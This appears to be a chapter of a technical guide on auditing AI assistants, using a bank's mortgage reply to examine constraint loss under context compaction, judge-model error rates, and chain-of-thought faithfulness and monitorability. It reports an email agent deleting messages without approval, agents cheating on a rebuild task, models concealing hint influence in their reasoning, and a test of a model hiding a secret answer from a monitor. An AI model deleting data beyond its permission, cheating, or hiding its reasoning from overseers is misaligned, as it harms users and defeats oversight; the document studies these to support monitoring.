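Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete them. The cause is also not fully settled. According to Windows Central, Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. A saved copy of the summary would show whether her instruction had survived.

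Wang and colleagues recreated the situation in an experiment. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary dropped the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them. It deleted emails in 2 of the other 25.

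| | Emails deleted | No emails deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint lost | 28 | 47 | 75 |
| Constraint kept | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The agent broke the rule in 37% of the sessions where the rule had been lost and in 8% of those where it had been kept, so losing the constraint made a violation much more likely. An auditor who looked only for deletions would have passed 70 sessions. In 47 of them the model no longer had the rule, so the instruction did not cause its good behaviour.

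The 100 sessions come from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. Fifteen summaries lost the constraint and five kept it, so the gap between 37% and 8% is a rough estimate. But even one uneventful session with a missing rule would show that observing behaviour can't replace checking the context.

### How often it happens

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations, one at a time, and checked whether each was still in the compacted text. On average, 17% survived across very different compaction methods. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of them, because the constraint was usually in the first message. With one summary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in research sessions but 6.7% in long chats.

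The length of the conversation explains some of the loss. The open models' summaries were a few hundred tokens long whether the original had 10,000 tokens or 100,000. In one set of tool-using conversations, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but at 100,000 the best open model kept only 36%. Summaries written by language models were also more likely to preserve a constraint if the user had stated it late in the conversation, which is a problem because people tend to state their constraints at the start.

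A further test measured what the loss did to behaviour. The model wrote its own replies and tool calls, and a judge model decided whether they complied with six of the constraints. Compliance was 27.8% when the model had never received the constraint, 73.4% when the constraint was somewhere in the full history, 31.8% after compaction, and 99.7% when the researchers restated it after the summary. To find how much of the constraint's possible benefit survived compaction, Wang and colleagues compare the gain over the first figure with the largest gain available:

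$$\frac{31.8 - 27.8}{99.7 - 27.8} \approx 0.06.$$

At a compliance rate of 31.8%, the constraint had lost almost all of its influence, because the model would have complied nearly as often without it. The 73.4% figure also shows that a rule can lose some of its influence while it is still in the context.

Salle and colleagues followed agents through many consecutive compactions. The agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no deriving the new version from the old one. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. The average number of rules dropped per summary was 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

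Some of the rise over time may reflect which models were still running. At the lowest threshold for compaction, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about five compactions per run across the study's benchmarks, while GPT-5.3-Codex averaged nearly 28. The later averages therefore probably come mostly from the models that lose more rules. The missing rules also don't explain why some agents started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Without a dated record of each summary, an investigator could easily have blamed compaction for the cheating.

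Summaries lost fewer constraints in sessions with real users. Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints in 44 coding sessions between people and agents, and the next summary kept 81% of them. With a judge model from a different company, the measured loss was 24.5% instead of 19%. The kind of constraint mattered most. Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change. Unlike a feature requirement, which leaves traces in the program's files, an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

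The studies behind the 17% and 81% figures measured different things. Wang and colleagues placed a single, mostly unrelated instruction at the start of a very long history and mainly used smaller open models. The other study used real Claude Code sessions, where more than a third of the constraints described what the user wanted built. A bank shouldn't assume either figure applies to its own assistant. It can measure its own rate by inserting known constraints into old conversations and then compacting those conversations.

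### Keeping constraints out of the summariser's hands

Where a constraint sits in the context strongly affects whether it survives. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models office rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something the rule prohibited. No model broke the rule when it was in the full context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of 189 runs. They never broke it when the summary kept it, and broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out, although the 38% includes runs in which Chen deliberately made the loss more likely.

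In a smaller test with three models, Chen moved the same rules to different parts of the context. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in a system message that the software excluded from compaction. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool result. For the bank, the referral and the ban on recommendations are therefore fairly safe in the system prompt, provided the software sends the prompt with every request. The charge is less safe because it arrives in a retrieved document.

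The choice of summarising model matters too. In Chen's tests, an agent running on GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, but the difference is a good reason to record which model wrote a summary as well as which model used it.

Telling the summarising model to keep every constraint helps, but not enough. When Wang and colleagues added such an instruction, retention in long chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

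Taking the job of preserving constraints away from the summariser gave much better results. A small model reads each user message as it arrives, looks for instructions meant to last, and adds them to a separate list with a short quotation as evidence. After every compaction, the software appends the list to the summary. Between 90% and 95% of constraints survived in the three settings tested, and the model complied with 93% to 96% of them. The extra reading took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of conversation.

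However, the extractor wouldn't have saved the mortgage charge, because it reads only what the user writes and the charge comes from the bank's policy. A list built this way would cover only the customer's side of the register.

Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, suits the bank's side better. The software keeps the rules in an area protected from compaction, restores them word for word after each summary, and checks that they are there. In Chen's main tests, this brought violations back to 0% and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the models still completed 99% of the permitted requests. Pinning works only for rules that someone can write as a quotable sentence, and a register entry is already in that form.

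Restoring a constraint doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user restated the constraint. In one of those 13, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The difference from Chen's 0% may come from task length. Chen graded one action taken soon after the summary, while the inbox agent received one reminder and could then work through hundreds of steps.

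For actions such as deleting email, the operator can use a stronger safeguard and have the software block the action until the user clicks a button. The inbox experiment omitted this barrier by design. No similar safeguard can make a model mention a charge, so the bank has to rely on getting the text to the model and then checking the reply.

### Comparing the register with the context

The register and the saved contexts allow a routine check at each compaction.

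1. Before the compaction, the software saves the context and lists the register entries in force, including any that the customer has added. It marks each one as present or absent.
2. It saves the summary, the prompt that requested it, and the name and version of the model that wrote it.
3. It tests the new context against the same list. Each entry that was present before is now kept, weakened, lost or contradicted.
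4. It restores every entry that isn't intact, using the wording in the register, and logs the restoration.
5. It saves the context again, because this final version is the one the model will receive.

If a compaction happens during a task, the software should run the check before the agent acts again, because a report the next morning would have been too late to help Yue.

In the third step, the software can check for pinned text by searching for the exact words. If a summary paraphrases a constraint, the software needs a judge model. In the program-rebuilding tests, Salle and colleagues showed the judge one summary at a time, told it to treat a rule as dropped unless the summary explicitly stated it, and asked for the relevant sentence as evidence. They also told it to ignore whether the agent had obeyed the rule. This matters for an audit because a summary can describe conduct that followed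 an instruction and still omit the instruction.

Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes vary from judge to judge. One of Salle's co-authors labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts. In 16 of the 21 disagreements examined, the judge had marked a rule as kept when the co-author thought it was gone, so the judge tended to miss losses. The judge that Wang and colleagues used agreed with a person on all 50 summaries in their check. Chen tried three judges, and one labelled every context as having lost the rule. Before relying on a judge, the bank should test it on summaries whose correct labels are already known.

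The bank also has to decide how much of a constraint a summary must keep. Suppose that, early in a long conversation, the customer had asked about overpaying, and the summary recorded only that she could overpay £15,000 and should speak to an adviser. M-01 would count as lost. If the summary added "charges may apply", M-01 would count as weakened, because the rate, the threshold and the reference to the balance would still be missing. In either case the software would restore the policy text. Otherwise, the model would keep relying on the incomplete first answer for the rest of the conversation.

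The actual mortgage conversation was much shorter. The customer asked one question and the software never compacted anything, so the check is a single comparison. M-01 was in force because £15,000 is more than 10% of £120,000. The saved request contains section 2 of the overpayment policy, version 7, with the 3% rate, the 10% threshold and the word "balance". It also contains the ban, the referral and the 60-word limit.

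The charge was in the context, so the bank can rule out the first of the nine possible causes, that only part of the policy reached the model. The charge was dropped from the answer after the software sent the request.

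## Checking which constraints the response honoured

The bank's employees can't read every reply the assistant sends, so the bank needs a routine for deciding whether each reply it checks honoured every constraint. It also needs to know how often those decisions are wrong.

### From an instruction to a verdict

The routine works through single constraints, like those in the register, so instructions must first be split into them. A model can do much of the splitting, but it does this poorly when given a long instruction all at once. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, built 707 instructions from the system prompts of 50 real agents, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. They cut each instruction into self-contained blocks, such as a task description or a tool's settings, and had GPT-4o extract the constraints block by block. Then they compared the blocks, because the details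 of one constraint can be spread across several, and people checked every result. The bank would face the same difficulty if one section of its policy gave the 3% rate and another defined "balance".

Next, the software marks which constraints applied. Suppose 100 customers ask about overpaying, 20 of them want to exceed the 10% allowance, and the assistant leaves the charge out of 10 of those 20 replies. The omission rate is 50%, but if the bank counted the other 80 replies as compliant, it would report 90% compliance. Qi and colleagues therefore exclude any conditional constraint whose condition the case doesn't meet. Software can check the condition for the charge from the balance and the question before the model answers. Other conditions depend on the reply. For example, a rule on formatting tables applies only if the reply contains a table.

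Each constraint then needs a suitable checker.

| Checker | Suitable for | Mortgage example | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier (a fixed program) | Counts, formats, exact words | The 60-word limit | Finding "3%" and passing "the 3% charge doesn't apply to you" |
| Judge model | Meaning | The ban on recommending products | Overlooking a recommendation phrased as a question |
| Judge model, then verifier | Facts a program can test once a model has found them | The charge | Extracting the wrong figure |
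| Person | Disputed or serious cases | Whether "some costs may arise" is enough | Inconsistency between reviewers |

Qi and colleagues use the combined method for a rule such as "the abstract should have at least 100 words". A model finds the abstract and a program counts the words. For the charge, a judge model can extract the amount from the reply, and a program can compare it with 3% of £3,000. The program would catch a reply that gave the charge as £450, which is 3% of the whole £15,000, while a judge that only looked for a mention of the charge would miss the error.

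The record for each constraint needs a verdict (met, partly met, not met or not applicable), the words in the reply that support it, and the name and version of the checker. "Partly met" is useful for a reply that mentions charges without giving the rate or the amount, but the bank shouldn't count it as a pass. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, scored replies both with partial credit and as pass or fail. A 48-word reply to a request for exactly 50 words earned 0.96 in partial credit but failed. On a rule against repeating any word, the average partial score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of replies complied.

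A single score for the whole reply hides more. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, propose one that sorts a query's constraints into mandatory, important and optional groups. If $C_g$ is the set of constraints in group $g$, $\alpha_g$ is the group's weight, and $S(c)$ is 1 when a judge model finds constraint $c$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \frac{\sum_g \alpha_g \sum_{c \in C_g} S(c)}{\sum_g \alpha_g |C_g|}.$$

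With equal weights, the mortgage reply would score 7.5 for honouring three of four constraints. It might score higher with real weights, because the method puts domain-specific requirements in the optional group. It might even score 10, because the method takes its constraints from the customer's query, and she didn't mention a charge.

Judging constraints one at a time is still better than asking a model for an overall mark. Hao and colleagues compared both methods with human grades for 1,000 responses. On a ten-point scale, the mean squared error was 0.50 for the score built from separate constraints and 4.72 for the overall mark. The comparison somewhat favours the first method, because the human graders also worked constraint by constraint. The bank can use the separate verdicts and leave out the final sum.

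### Checking a reply against formal rules

Some policies are exact enough to write as logical rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Automated Reasoning checks for assistants whose operators have written such rules. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, a check translates a conversation into premises, such as how long an employee has worked for a company, and claims, such as "you are eligible for parental leave". It then tests the claims against the rules and returns one or more of seven results.

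| Result | Meaning | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the claims, given the premises | Send the reply and log the result |
| Invalid | The claims contradict the rules | Rewrite the reply |
| Satisfiable | The claims hold under some conditions but not others | Add the missing conditions or ask the user |
| Impossible | The premises conflict, or the rules do | Ask the user to clarify, then review the policy |
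| Translation ambiguous | The models that translate the text disagree | Ask the user to clarify |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the processing limits | Shorten it or send a fallback message |
| No translations | Nothing in the text matches the policy's variables | Send it unchecked or use another kind of check |

The "satisfiable" result is designed to catch answers that leave out conditions. If a company grants parental leave only to employees who give written notice, a plain "yes" is right for some employees and wrong for others. The result comes with one scenario where the claim is true and another where it is false, and the difference between them shows the missing condition.

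The mortgage reply might pass anyway. The bank allows the customer to overpay £15,000, so if the rules have a variable for permission, "yes, you can overpay" is valid. The charge is a consequence of overpaying and doesn't affect permission. The check would catch the omission only if it translated "you can overpay" as "you can overpay without a charge", which goes beyond the reply's wording. A formal check tests the claims in a reply, so it can miss an omission when all the claims are true.

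Its other limits affect what the bank should log. A valid result covers only the claims that the check could translate, and lists the rest in a separate field. The proof also depends on the translation, which models produce and can get wrong. The check ignores passages the operator has marked as source material, so version 7 of the overpayment policy would have no effect until someone updated the formal rules to match.

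A check may also fail to run. With two of the three interfaces AWS describes, the request succeeds even if the developer forgot to tag the text for checking. The only sign is a usage counter that reads zero, so the bank should store this counter with every response. When the check does run, it reports problems but doesn't block the reply. AWS suggests having the model rewrite a faulty reply and checking it again, usually for at most two to five rounds. The bank should keep every draft, because otherwise the record would show only the compliant reply and not the first failure.

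### What a judge model's mistakes do to the totals

A judge model can look for omissions directly, but even a fairly accurate one will raise many false alarms when omissions are rare. Suppose the bank checks four constraints in each of 1,500 replies, for a total of 6,000 checks, and the assistant has violated the constraint in 5% of them. The judge catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of compliant cases (its specificity).

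| | Judge reports a violation | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No violation | 285 | 5,415 | 5,700 |
| Total | 555 | 5,445 | 6,000 |

More than half of the 555 reports are false alarms. If only 1% of the checks were violations, the judge would find 54 of the 60 violations and raise 297 false alarms, so about 15% of its reports would be correct. The bank therefore shouldn't enter a judge's report in a decision record as a finding until a person has confirmed it, at least for a constraint as serious as the charge.

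The judge's totals are also misleading. It reports violations in 9.25% of the checks, nearly twice the true rate. If the bank knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0925 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.05.$$

The correction is sensitive to small mistakes in those rates. If the bank used a specificity of 93% in the formula, it would get a violation rate of about 2.7%.

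Measuring sensitivity takes care because the 30 missed violations are among the 5,445 passes. A reviewer who reads only the violations the judge reports will never see them, and a random sample of 200 passes would contain about one. The bank can instead take replies that state the charge, delete that sentence from some of them, and count how many of the omissions the judge finds. It should also include paraphrases and half-statements, because clean deletions are probably the easiest to spot. The judge should preferably be a different model from the assistant, since a model grading its own work may miss the same things it missed when writing.

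Verifiers make mistakes too, although they make the same ones every time. Vasileva audited an earlier version of her test, which had 30 verifiers, and found problems in 5,733 (10.2%) of the 55,962 failures they had reported. Most of these came from notes that models had added to their answers. For example, a model might write an essay without the letter "j" but fail because it added a note saying it had avoided "j". One known fault remains in the current version. About 27% of the failures she sampled on a rule about listing items in order were correct answers in a format that the verifier couldn't read.

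Some replies also passed the check without serving the constraint's purpose. When models had to include a certain number of code blocks, 82.4% of the replies that passed used empty ones. Similarly, a bank that tested for the phrase "early repayment charge" could pass replies that used the phrase but never told the customer she would pay the charge.

### How often models miss constraints

Vasileva gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types such as writing exactly three paragraphs, including certain words or avoiding a letter. Programs checked whether the replies met each constraint. When a task had eight constraints, the models met about 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met every constraint in fewer than half of its replies once a task had seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below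 half with three or fewer constraints.

The chance of meeting all eight constraints can't be worked out from the 41% success rate for each one by assuming that the constraints are independent. That would give $0.41^8$, or about 0.08%, and the actual rate was some 70 times higher.

The main error is to treat 15 different models as one average model. Suppose one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets 2%. Their average is 41%. The first model meets all eight about 17% of the time and the second almost never, so together they succeed in more than 8% of replies. The average of the eighth powers is always at least as large as the eighth power of the average:

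$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m^8 \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right)^8.$$

In Vasileva's results for eight constraints, the models' rates ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.5. Raising each rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%.

That still falls short of 5.7%, partly because failures cluster in some replies and leave others with none. A reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on the sentence count, and a refusal breaks most constraints at once. Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent, which is fair for most pairs of constraints, but her prediction based on independence was about 4 percentage points too low at eight constraints. The bank should therefore count the replies that meet every constraint rather than calculate that number from an average.

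The 41% figure isn't an estimate of how often an assistant would omit a charge. Vasileva chose constraints that a program could verify, which excluded factual accuracy and tone, and some of the rest were more like puzzles than office rules. Formatting also affected the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer inside the requested tags only 47% of the time, so the verifiers often scored its reasoning along with its answer. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it has no results for later ones such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which may well do better.

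AGENTIF tested older models on more realistic instructions and found the same gap between the share of constraints met and the share of instructions followed completely. OpenAI's o1-mini met the most constraints, 59.8%, but followed 26.9% of instructions completely. No model followed more than 27.2% completely. A judge model scored many of the constraints, so these figures include its errors.

Retrying helps less than expected. Vasileva let three models make five attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. At best, this raised the success rate by 22 to 24 percentage points. Independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54, but the models tended to fail the same tasks again. If a check finds that a reply omits the charge, the bank's software could instead calculate the charge and add a fixed sentence from the register. The record should then show that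 the software wrote the sentence, or a later reviewer will credit the model with it.

### When requirements hold and a prohibition fails

If an assistant always honours one constraint, an auditor may wrongly assume that it honours the rest. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran a scripted conversation about a software fault with 12 models. On the second turn, the model received a policy with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting or wording. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the model had to write a detailed report on the fault, and programs checked the report against all eight rules.

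Gamage's main result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 in one model, Mistral Large 3, while compliance with requirements held at 100%. The only prohibition behind this fall is the rule against bullet points. Each figure below comes from 30 runs of that model.

| Rule | Type | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | Requirement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
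| Begin with a status label | Requirement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | Requirement | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | Prohibition | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | Prohibition | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | Prohibition | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | Prohibition | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use "however" | Prohibition | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, but the other three prohibitions held in at least 87% of runs. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the 12 models. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, broke no rules in these conversations. Another, Qwen 3.5, included the audit tag in only 23% to 47% of runs, so it failed that requirement far more often than it broke four of the five prohibitions.

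Differences between the individual rules could explain the results more simply than a general difficulty with following prohibitions. The model tends to use bullet points and code blocks in detailed technical reports, so the rules against them conflict with its habits, while few reports need the word "however". The requirements were also easier to follow because each earlier reply that included the incident number gave the model an example to copy. Gamage thinks the main cause is that the model gives less attention to the policy as the conversation grows, but acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out copying as the reason the model kept following the requirements.

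Vasileva's results also count against a general rule. She gave models some pairs of constraints that no text could satisfy together. When one constraint required digits and the other banned them, the models usually obeyed the ban. But when they had to include a word containing a banned letter, they nearly always included the word.

The easiest constraint for the bank to check may be the least informative. The referral to an adviser appears in almost the same words every time, so a monitoring screen could show 100% compliance with it for months. That would be no evidence that responses honoured the constraint on the charge or the ban on recommendations.

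### Qualifications that go missing

The charge differs from most of these test constraints because it qualifies a true statement. Hao and colleagues studied a similar problem they call intent hallucination, where an answer neglects part of the question or responds to something that isn't in it. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to list explorers from Spain who had sailed around the world. It named Magellan, who was born in Portugal, though its statements about him were accurate. Across the factual questions in the study, between 14% and 98% of flawed answers contained no factual error, depending on the model and topic. An ordinary fact-check would pass those answers, and it would pass the mortgage reply too.

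The error analysis suggests some places to look for missed constraints. The seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, handled places, times and quantities fairly well, but more often missed the main subject or action in the question. They also tended to give famous names that didn't fit. Some responses gave an answer even after stating that it might not satisfy the question. A checker can search for such statements, although the mortgage reply contains none.

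Models also carried on when something essential was missing. When Hao and colleagues removed a document the task required, GPT-4o responded correctly in at most 12% of cases. Models sometimes invented the missing article or changed the task without saying so. An assistant that never received the overpayment policy might still quote a plausible charge, which is another reason to compare the figure in the reply with the register.

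A summary can lose a qualification and still be otherwise accurate. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. A typical overgeneralisation turns "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. If people overgeneralised in 20% of summaries, for example, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that the models did so in about 55%.

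Models also add fewer caveats by default than they once did. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of models' answers to medical questions in 2022 but in only 0.97% in 2025. The decline may not harm patients, since "I am not a doctor" gives them no information about their own case, but an operator whose service needs a disclaimer should list it as a requirement and test for it after every change of model, even if earlier models supplied it unprompted.

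The charge is also conditional, and the models tested in AGENTIF followed conditional constraints less often than plainly stated ones. GPT-4o followed 58.0% of the plain constraints and 35.1% of the conditional ones, and no model followed more than 41.5% of the conditional ones. These models are now old, but the bank should still test M-01 separately, using questions on both sides of the 10% threshold. Questions just above it matter most, because a customer who overpays by £12,500 would owe only £15, and a model might leave out such a small charge.

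### The verdict on the mortgage reply

The bank might decide that a reply meets M-01, the register's entry for the charge, if it tells the customer she will pay a charge and gives either the amount (£90) or the rule for calculating it. "Charges may apply" would partly meet M-01. A reply that mentioned no charge, or denied there was one, would not meet it. The check then produces these entries.

| ID | Did it apply? | Checker | Verdict | Evidence |
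|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-01: state the charge | Yes, since £15,000 exceeds £12,000 | Judge model and verifier, confirmed by a person | Not met | No mention of a charge, a rate or a cost |
| M-02: recommend no product | Yes | Judge model | Met | The reply names no product |
| M-03: refer to an adviser | Yes | Verifier | Met | "Please speak to one of our mortgage advisers" |
| U-01: at most 60 words | Yes | Verifier | Met | 30 words |

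The bank runs the same check on the model's untrimmed text and gets the same four verdicts. The charge doesn't appear in that text, so the bank's software can't have cut it before display. The saved response also shows no switch to a second model. The retrieval fault was already excluded, so six of the nine possible causes remain, including a misapplied 10% and chance in the sampling.

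## Asking the model for its reasons

Six causes remain, and the easiest next step is to ask the model. Suppose the bank reopens the conversation and asks why the reply didn't mention the early repayment charge. The model answers that the charge wasn't relevant because the customer had asked only whether she could overpay.

The answer "not relevant" fits at least three of the six causes but isn't itself one of them. A model that calculated 10% of the original £160,000 loan would have found no charge to mention. A model that was short of space, or that left costs to the adviser, might also call the charge irrelevant. The answer is worth keeping, but the bank has to decide what kind of evidence it is.

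### Three texts about one answer

The bank might have the chain of thought, the provider's summary of it, and the explanation it just requested from the model. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, rather than merely sounding plausible.

Let $x$ be the context, $z$ the chain of thought and $y$ the answer. The model writes $z$ first, then writes $y$ with both $x$ and $z$ as input:

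$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

The chain of thought can therefore affect the answer. If the model works out the £90 there, the reply is probably more likely to state it. But the answer also depends directly on $x$, so the 60-word limit can shorten the reply without appearing in $z$.

An explanation requested after the answer can't have affected it. The model generates the explanation from the old transcript and the bank's question, in which the bank names the charge that the reply left out. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model reporting on its own answer may have an advantage over an outside reader, because it can draw on the internal computation behind the answer as well as the text. They haven't yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own transcripts than on another model's. To keep any such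 advantage, the bank should question the same model version and resend the encrypted reasoning.

| Text | What it can show about the charge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | That the model worked out the £90, or used the wrong balance, before it answered | It can omit an influence or give a different justification |
| Provider's summary | The same, if the summariser kept it | The summariser may have dropped the charge |
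| Explanation requested afterwards | How the model now describes the omission | The model can build a plausible reason around a charge it had overlooked |

Operators usually get only the summary. Suppose the chain of thought mentions the charge half the time, and the summariser keeps the mention 70% of the time. The summary would then not mention the charge in 65% of cases, and in 23% of those (15 of every 65), the chain of thought did mention it.

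OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, on long simulated cyberattacks. Answering a mortgage question is a much shorter task, but the bank's record should still distinguish a missing summary from one that doesn't mention the charge.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

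Researchers measure faithfulness by adding something to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known study of this kind, which Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice exam questions and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a reviewer can't treat length as a sign of faithfulness. Models that learned through further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

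Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another said that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, and a third supposedly came from a leaked answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. A judge model found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

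Acknowledgement was most common for the leaked answer key, at 79.4%, and least common for the supposed earlier answer, at 35.5%. That counts against the idea that reasoning mainly leaves out what would look bad. The low rate for the earlier answer also matters for assistants, because a tendency to stay consistent with earlier turns could shape many of their replies.

These rates depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. A different procedure, which combined keywords with three other judges, raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, since almost any added text can change an uncertain answer. A bank therefore can't apply a faithfulness rate from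 these studies to its own assistant.

In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint, using a slightly different selection of 10,506 cases.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

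When the answer didn't mention the hint, the chain of thought did about 82% of the time. In the most extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers mentioned the hint, but 93% of the chains of thought did.

The keyword search is crude because its terms included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by accident in reasoning thousands of tokens long. Young treats the gap as a sign that models hide the influence, but a model asked to pick one of four options has little reason to list what influenced it. Even so, the result suggests that most of the readable evidence is in the raw reasoning, which the bank's provider encrypts.

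### When the task needs written reasoning

Hint experiments may understate how much reasoning can reveal, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. Young notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has argued that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. If a model can't do a task without writing down intermediate steps, it has to write them somewhere.

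OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could secretly solve a maths problem while working on a programming task, and hide the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always caught it.

Leaving out a sentence takes no such effort, and neither does finding 10% of £160,000. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra solves half of the competition maths problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result, but either model can easily calculate a percentage without writing out its reasoning.

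The chain of thought is more useful for confirming the wrong-balance explanation than for ruling it out. If it contains "10% of £160,000 is £16,000, so no charge", the bank has good evidence that the model used the wrong figure. If it contains no calculation, the model may still have made the same mistake without writing it down.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well a reader, called the monitor and usually another model, can work out what a model did from the text it produced. OpenAI measures it by having a model perform a task and asking the monitor about the result. In some tests the researchers make one change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the answer. The bank's question about the word limit has the same form.

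Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length. It remained in a test that added patients' opinions to health questions. The opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of them. Astra's final answers did acknowledge the opinions more often than Sol's, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the reasoning is always more revealing than the answer.

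Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or thinking about something unrelated. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. An operator's instruction about tone or confidentiality might therefore change the reasoning as well as the reply.

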